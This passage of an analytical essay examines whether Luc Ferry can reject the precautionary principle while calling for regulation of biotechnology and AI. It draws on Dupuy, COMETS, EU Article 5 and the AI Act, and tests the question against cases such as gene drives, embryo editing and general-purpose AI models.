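Ferry is most specific about who should regulate when he discusses four official reports on human enhancement. An American report drafted in 2002 called for massive investment, and one from President George W. Bush's bioethics council in 2003 recommended that medicine stick to therapy. A 2004 report for the European Commission also opposed genetic enhancement, on grounds of equality. Ferry prefers the fourth, which the European Parliament published in 2009, because it took both the dangers and the benefits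 seriously and began to consider the conditions for international regulation.

Ferry wants international rules, and his 2023 article says the law should frame and regulate transhumanism "like any freedom". He describes himself there as an economic liberal who still relies on the state to define the common good and distrusts companies so powerful that they escape political control. These views rule out leaving biotechnology to the market, but they don't specify a regulatory authority, a licensing procedure, a list of forbidden techniques, or a rule for deciding when a treatment is safe enough. Vilaça, whose review covers the conclusion of the 2016 book, agrees that global regulation is necessary but says that neither he nor Ferry has a proposal for it.

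### Artificial intelligence

In 2016 Ferry treated AI as one technology among several. In 2025 he published a book about it, *IA*, subtitled *grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?* (great replacement or complementarity?). The publisher's description lists seven questions, on subjects including companies without employees, creative and conscious machines, and immortality. One is "how to regulate?", and the last is how to ward off fear by organising cooperation between people and AI. According to the description, no politician has yet grasped what is at stake.

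The sources consulted do not include Ferry's answer on regulation or his views on the European Union's AI Act, a pause in development, or how Europe should respond to competition between the United States and China. He may have addressed all of these in the book or in interviews.

His earlier writing touches on competition but doesn't settle whether he would accept slower European development in exchange for stricter rules. In 2016 he reported the argument of the first American study that less scrupulous countries, such as North Korea, would overtake the United States if it held back on enhancement, but he did not adopt that argument. In 2023 he named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei alongside the American giants as funders of transhumanist research and called both groups monstrous oligopolies, which shows that he distrusts very large companies on both sides of the Pacific.

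In the 2023 article, Ferry dismisses "strong AI", meaning a machine with consciousness and emotions, as a far-fetched hypothesis that he does not believe for a second. This does not commit him to thinking superintelligence impossible, because a system could outperform people at every task without being conscious. According to the description of the 2025 book, most researchers in the field expect artificial general intelligence, or "super-AI", within a decade. The description defines this as AI able to surpass people in every domain, but does not establish whether Ferry agrees with the researchers or what limits he would put on such a system.

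The only source from 2026 is AgoraVox's *La nullité des politiques*, a page published on 20 June that presents a joint masterclass on AI by Ferry and Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who writes about transhumanism. The title, roughly "the uselessness of politicians", repeats Ferry's complaint of ten years earlier, but the accompanying summary includes no specific measure.

The complaint that politicians have done nothing is harder to defend for AI in Europe than it was for platforms in 2015. The AI Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, sets conditions on those it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other systems largely alone. This broadly resembles the middle way that Ferry recommends. But *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes the European approach as strongly precautionary, the quality Ferry most dislikes in French law. It is therefore unclear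 whether he would approve of the Act or oppose it.

The Act also gives a public body power over the largest companies, and Ferry's own account includes no such body. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). Ferry published his book on 15 January 2025, before those powers took effect, so any answer it contains could not consider how the Commission uses them.

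## Can he reject precaution and still call for regulation?

In *La revolución transhumanista*, Ferry says that "regulation" is the key word for dealing with the new biotechnologies, but he also calls the precautionary principle unfortunate. The techniques he wants to limit include irreversible changes to the human genome, whose consequences are hard to foresee. He seems to want governments to act on uncertain dangers, as the precautionary principle requires, even though he rejects that principle.

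Rejecting precaution and calling for regulation contradict each other only if uncertain harm is Ferry's reason for wanting limits. He might have another reason, since someone can oppose a technique because its intended result is wrong, even if it works as planned.

No critic seems to have accused Ferry in print of inconsistency for rejecting precaution while calling for regulation. Vilaça quotes his attack on precaution and endorses his call for regulation in the same review, but does not connect the two. Parra Ferreras treats regulation as indispensable and does not discuss the precautionary principle. The publisher's description of a book-length study, *Regulation as the key word in new technologies*, only repeats that regulation is urgent. The test of Ferry's consistency below is therefore this report's own analysis, not a summary of an existing debate.

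### Damage and human nature

One defence of Ferry is that precaution deals with risks of damage, while the regulation he calls for deals with what human beings should become. The best support for this defence comes from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who argues in *Les rêves de la raison* (2004), the preface to a collection on precaution, that the principle is limited to assessing risks and so leaves out the most important effects of a new technology.

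Dupuy says a risk has three parts: a possible outcome that counts as damage, a likelihood, and a group of people whose loss of well-being measures the damage. Some effects of technology have none of these. For example, the National Science Foundation, an American funding agency, said that nanotechnology would change civilisation. Nobody can say whether that change would be good or bad, how likely it is, or how it would affect a population's overall well-being. Dupuy adds that international law and trade rules accept almost no objection to a technology except its risks. A government could hardly impose a moratorium on research on the grounds that the research would change our image of the human person.

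If doctors had a perfectly safe way to produce a posthuman child, a regulator who cared only about precaution would have no objection, but Ferry would still object. A similar distinction arises with animal embryos containing human cells, which researchers hope to use to grow organs for transplant. According to *Science, risques et principe de précaution* (2021), an opinion from COMETS, the ethics committee of France's national research centre, the Conseil d'État identified one set of questions about health and safety and another about blurring the boundary between species. Precaution covers the first set, and Ferry's question about manufacturing a new species is closer to the second.

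French law already contains the kind of rule Ferry needs. The article of the civil code that bans inherited genetic changes also forbids anyone to harm "the integrity of the human species". The article does not mention scientific uncertainty, and the ban does not lapse when research removes a doubt. A legislature can therefore regulate on grounds of human nature without relying on precaution.

But Dupuy is an awkward ally for Ferry. He sides with the followers of Jonas, calls his own approach "catastrophism" and thinks precaution is too weak. He also thinks the quarrel between deep ecologists and humanists who want to break away from nature misses the point, because the new technologies treat nature, life and the mind as machines that engineers can rebuild. If people come to see themselves as machines, he asks, in whose name will they decide how to use this power? This is a problem for Ferry's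 test of whether a technique makes us more human, since the technique may change what we mean by "human". I don't think it defeats the test, because people argue usefully about justice without a fixed definition of it.

The larger problem is that Ferry must still answer the first question, even if he has a second one to ask. Travier, in *Le transhumanisme en question(s)*, separates the two much as this defence does, but he keeps both. He starts with precaution, which concerns whether we control the means well enough to get the result we want without serious side effects, not whether that result is worth wanting.

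Ferry raises the question of risk himself. Vilaça reports that Ferry opens his chapter on the objections to transhumanism by saying that the most serious ones are not always the most sophisticated, and often come from common sense. The common-sense objection he has in mind is that the interventions may be dangerous. He makes the remark about aspirin at this point, so he mocks the precautionary principle after raising the concern it is meant to address.

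### Is zero risk the real target?

Perhaps Ferry rejects only a version of precaution that tolerates no risk at all. COMETS makes almost the same argument as Ferry does with his aspirin example, calling it absurd to apply precaution so strictly that no new medicine could reach patients. It also warns that imagining the worst whenever there is doubt could paralyse technology and the economy.

Yet COMETS defends the principle and thinks it belongs in the constitution. Its example of a justified use is REACH, the European system for registering and authorising chemicals, which potentially covers 60,000 substances. One can therefore accept Ferry's point about aspirin without rejecting precaution.

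On this reading, Ferry's position is fairly close to Article 5. Proportionate measures fall between a general ban and doing nothing, and he wants regulators to take that middle course. He even recommends something like the article's risk assessment when he discusses extending human life. He concedes that science has made no real progress on this yet, but wants people to start thinking now about pensions, population and unequal access to treatment.

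The limits still differ in how long they last. Measures under Article 5 are provisional, whereas Ferry would presumably never lift a ban on manufacturing a new species.

His wording partly supports this reading, since he says aspirin would be off the market if we *always* followed the principle. But he calls the principle unfortunate and blames it for Europe's technological lag, without separating a moderate version from an extreme one. The reading also weakens his case considerably, because it leaves him with no objection to Article 5 as written.

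### Precaution under another name

The case against Ferry starts from his impatience with governments. He praises critics of enhancement such as Francis Fukuyama, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas for seeing that we must anticipate the questions these technologies will raise. He wants limits before anyone makes a posthuman. If a change is irreversible, limits set after harm is proven are useless, and this is also the main reason for having a precautionary principle.

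Ferry also relies on fear. He argues that not everything should be permitted, partly because the prospect of monstrous hybrids terrifies almost everyone. This looks very much like Jonas's heuristics of fear, although Ferry had dismissed fears of runaway technology as myth in 1992.

Acting before harm occurs is not always precaution. A law against selling kidneys applies before any particular seller has suffered, and it does not depend on a scientific dispute. Ferry can likewise say that he opposes a posthuman species because of what it would be, however likely or unlikely it is to cause harm.

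That reply does not work for the safety of embryo repair, where the uncertainty is about whether the treatment will injure the child or later generations. Either Ferry would let regulators delay a treatment until researchers have studied this risk, in which case he accepts precaution, or his regulation leaves out the danger most parents would ask about first. So the charge of inconsistency is fair on safety, unless he accepts a moderate form of the principle he attacks.

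Ferry could answer that acting before there is proof is usually wasteful, but a study for the European Environment Agency, cited by COMETS, suggests otherwise. It examined 88 cases and found only four in which precaution had been needless and costly, including the vaccination of about 50 million Americans in 1976 against a flu that never became a pandemic. However, a review of known alarms cannot count the useful inventions that caution prevented, so it does not settle how much is lost through precaution.

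### A crop, an embryo and an AI model

Suppose there is scientific evidence that a new genetically modified oilseed rape could pass a gene to wild plants and do grave, irreversible damage to biodiversity. Article 5 would require a risk assessment and measures such as buffer zones, small trial plots or a temporary halt to sowing. Ferry's question about making people more human does not apply to a plant. His general formula of setting limits case by case would allow the same measures, but it does not specify when regulators should use them.

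A gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population, would be a harder case. COMETS describes an experiment in which researchers used one to disable a fertility gene in the main mosquito carrier of human malaria. The laboratory population died out within a few generations. Releasing such mosquitoes might save many lives, but it might also be impossible to undo. Article 5 would at least require the authorities to assess the ecological damage, while Ferry's argument for eliminating diseases would favour release.

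Article 5 does not apply to heritable editing of human embryos, because the possible damage is to people. A precautionary principle for health would probably require a moratorium while research continued. COMETS warns that CRISPR has unpredictable effects and that altering one gene may disturb several functions. Ferry would permit repairing a gene that causes a serious disease but forbid manufacturing a new species.

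The twins born in China in 2018 fall between these two. The scientist He Jiankui had edited their genes to make them resistant to HIV. The edit did not repair an inherited disease, and resistance to a virus does not make a child posthuman, so it is unclear whether Ferry's test would permit it. A precautionary regulator could refuse it because too little was known about its safety. If research removed those doubts, precaution would offer no reason to refuse, and the only remaining question would be Ferry's, about what sort of people we want to make.

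A general-purpose AI model can write, program and analyse data for almost any purpose. Article 5 has little to do with most of its dangers, such as fraud and surveillance, because they are not environmental damage. Its electricity consumption does affect the environment, but that effect is largely known, so it is a matter for prevention rather than precaution.

COMETS proposes a broader approach to AI, in which governments should practise prevention immediately where a use is certain to have devastating effects. To invoke precaution, they would have to show that the effects are unpredictable, unquantifiable and irreversible for future generations. The committee directs these concerns at applications because it considers basic research too general to be the problem. This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which a company can release before anyone knows how people will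 use it.

Ferry's test about human nature fits badly too, because a model does not alter anybody's body or genes. His distrust of companies that escape political control is more relevant. Dupuy also says that risk assessment misses effects on power, such as a handful of firms taking control of the means of producing life. Concern about power would justify rules on who controls a model. But to justify delaying a model because it might cause irreversible damage that nobody can yet estimate, Ferry would still need the kind of reasoning he rejects.

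### How reviewers have read him

Reviewers disagree about which side Ferry is on. Le Quotidien du Médecin's reviewer of the 2016 book calls him "very humanist" and shares his fears. The reviewer also suggests that his discussion of the retinal implant may reflect those fears more than any real danger. Such fears are odd in Ferry, because he regards the precautionary principle as a symptom of fear.

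Another review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, of a book against transhumanism by Jacques Testart and Agnès Rousseaux, names Ferry as a supporter of the movement. It attributes to him the view that the revolution is inevitable, that people must tear themselves away from nature, and that a human being will be no more than an algorithm. The claim about nature describes his humanism fairly, and he does expect general bans to fail. The claim about algorithms is wrong, since he rejects the posthuman project and does not believe in conscious machines. The description of him as a worried humanist is more accurate, although it leaves out how strongly he supports repairing embryos.

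Vilaça considers the book a good introduction but gives its readers seven warnings. He objects that Ferry presents transhumanism as an American ideology with prophets and clergy before offering any argument. Vilaça traces the movement to Britain, and to Oxford in particular. He also says that transhumanism does not imply atheism, and that its supporters do not expect science to answer every human question. More importantly for the argument about precaution, he points out that leading defenders of enhancement, including Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, have warned about misuse, so a person can support enhancement and still worry about its risks.

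Like Ferry, Vilaça wants regulation but offers no concrete proposal. He wants governments to think about global rules even before some of the techniques exist, though he has little hope that states or international bodies will be able to restrain the companies, or even be interested in doing so. His main reason for acting early is that a free market in enhancement could worsen inequality. Ferry could adopt that reason without relying on the precautionary principle, but he would still need another way to decide when an embryo treatment is safe enough to use.
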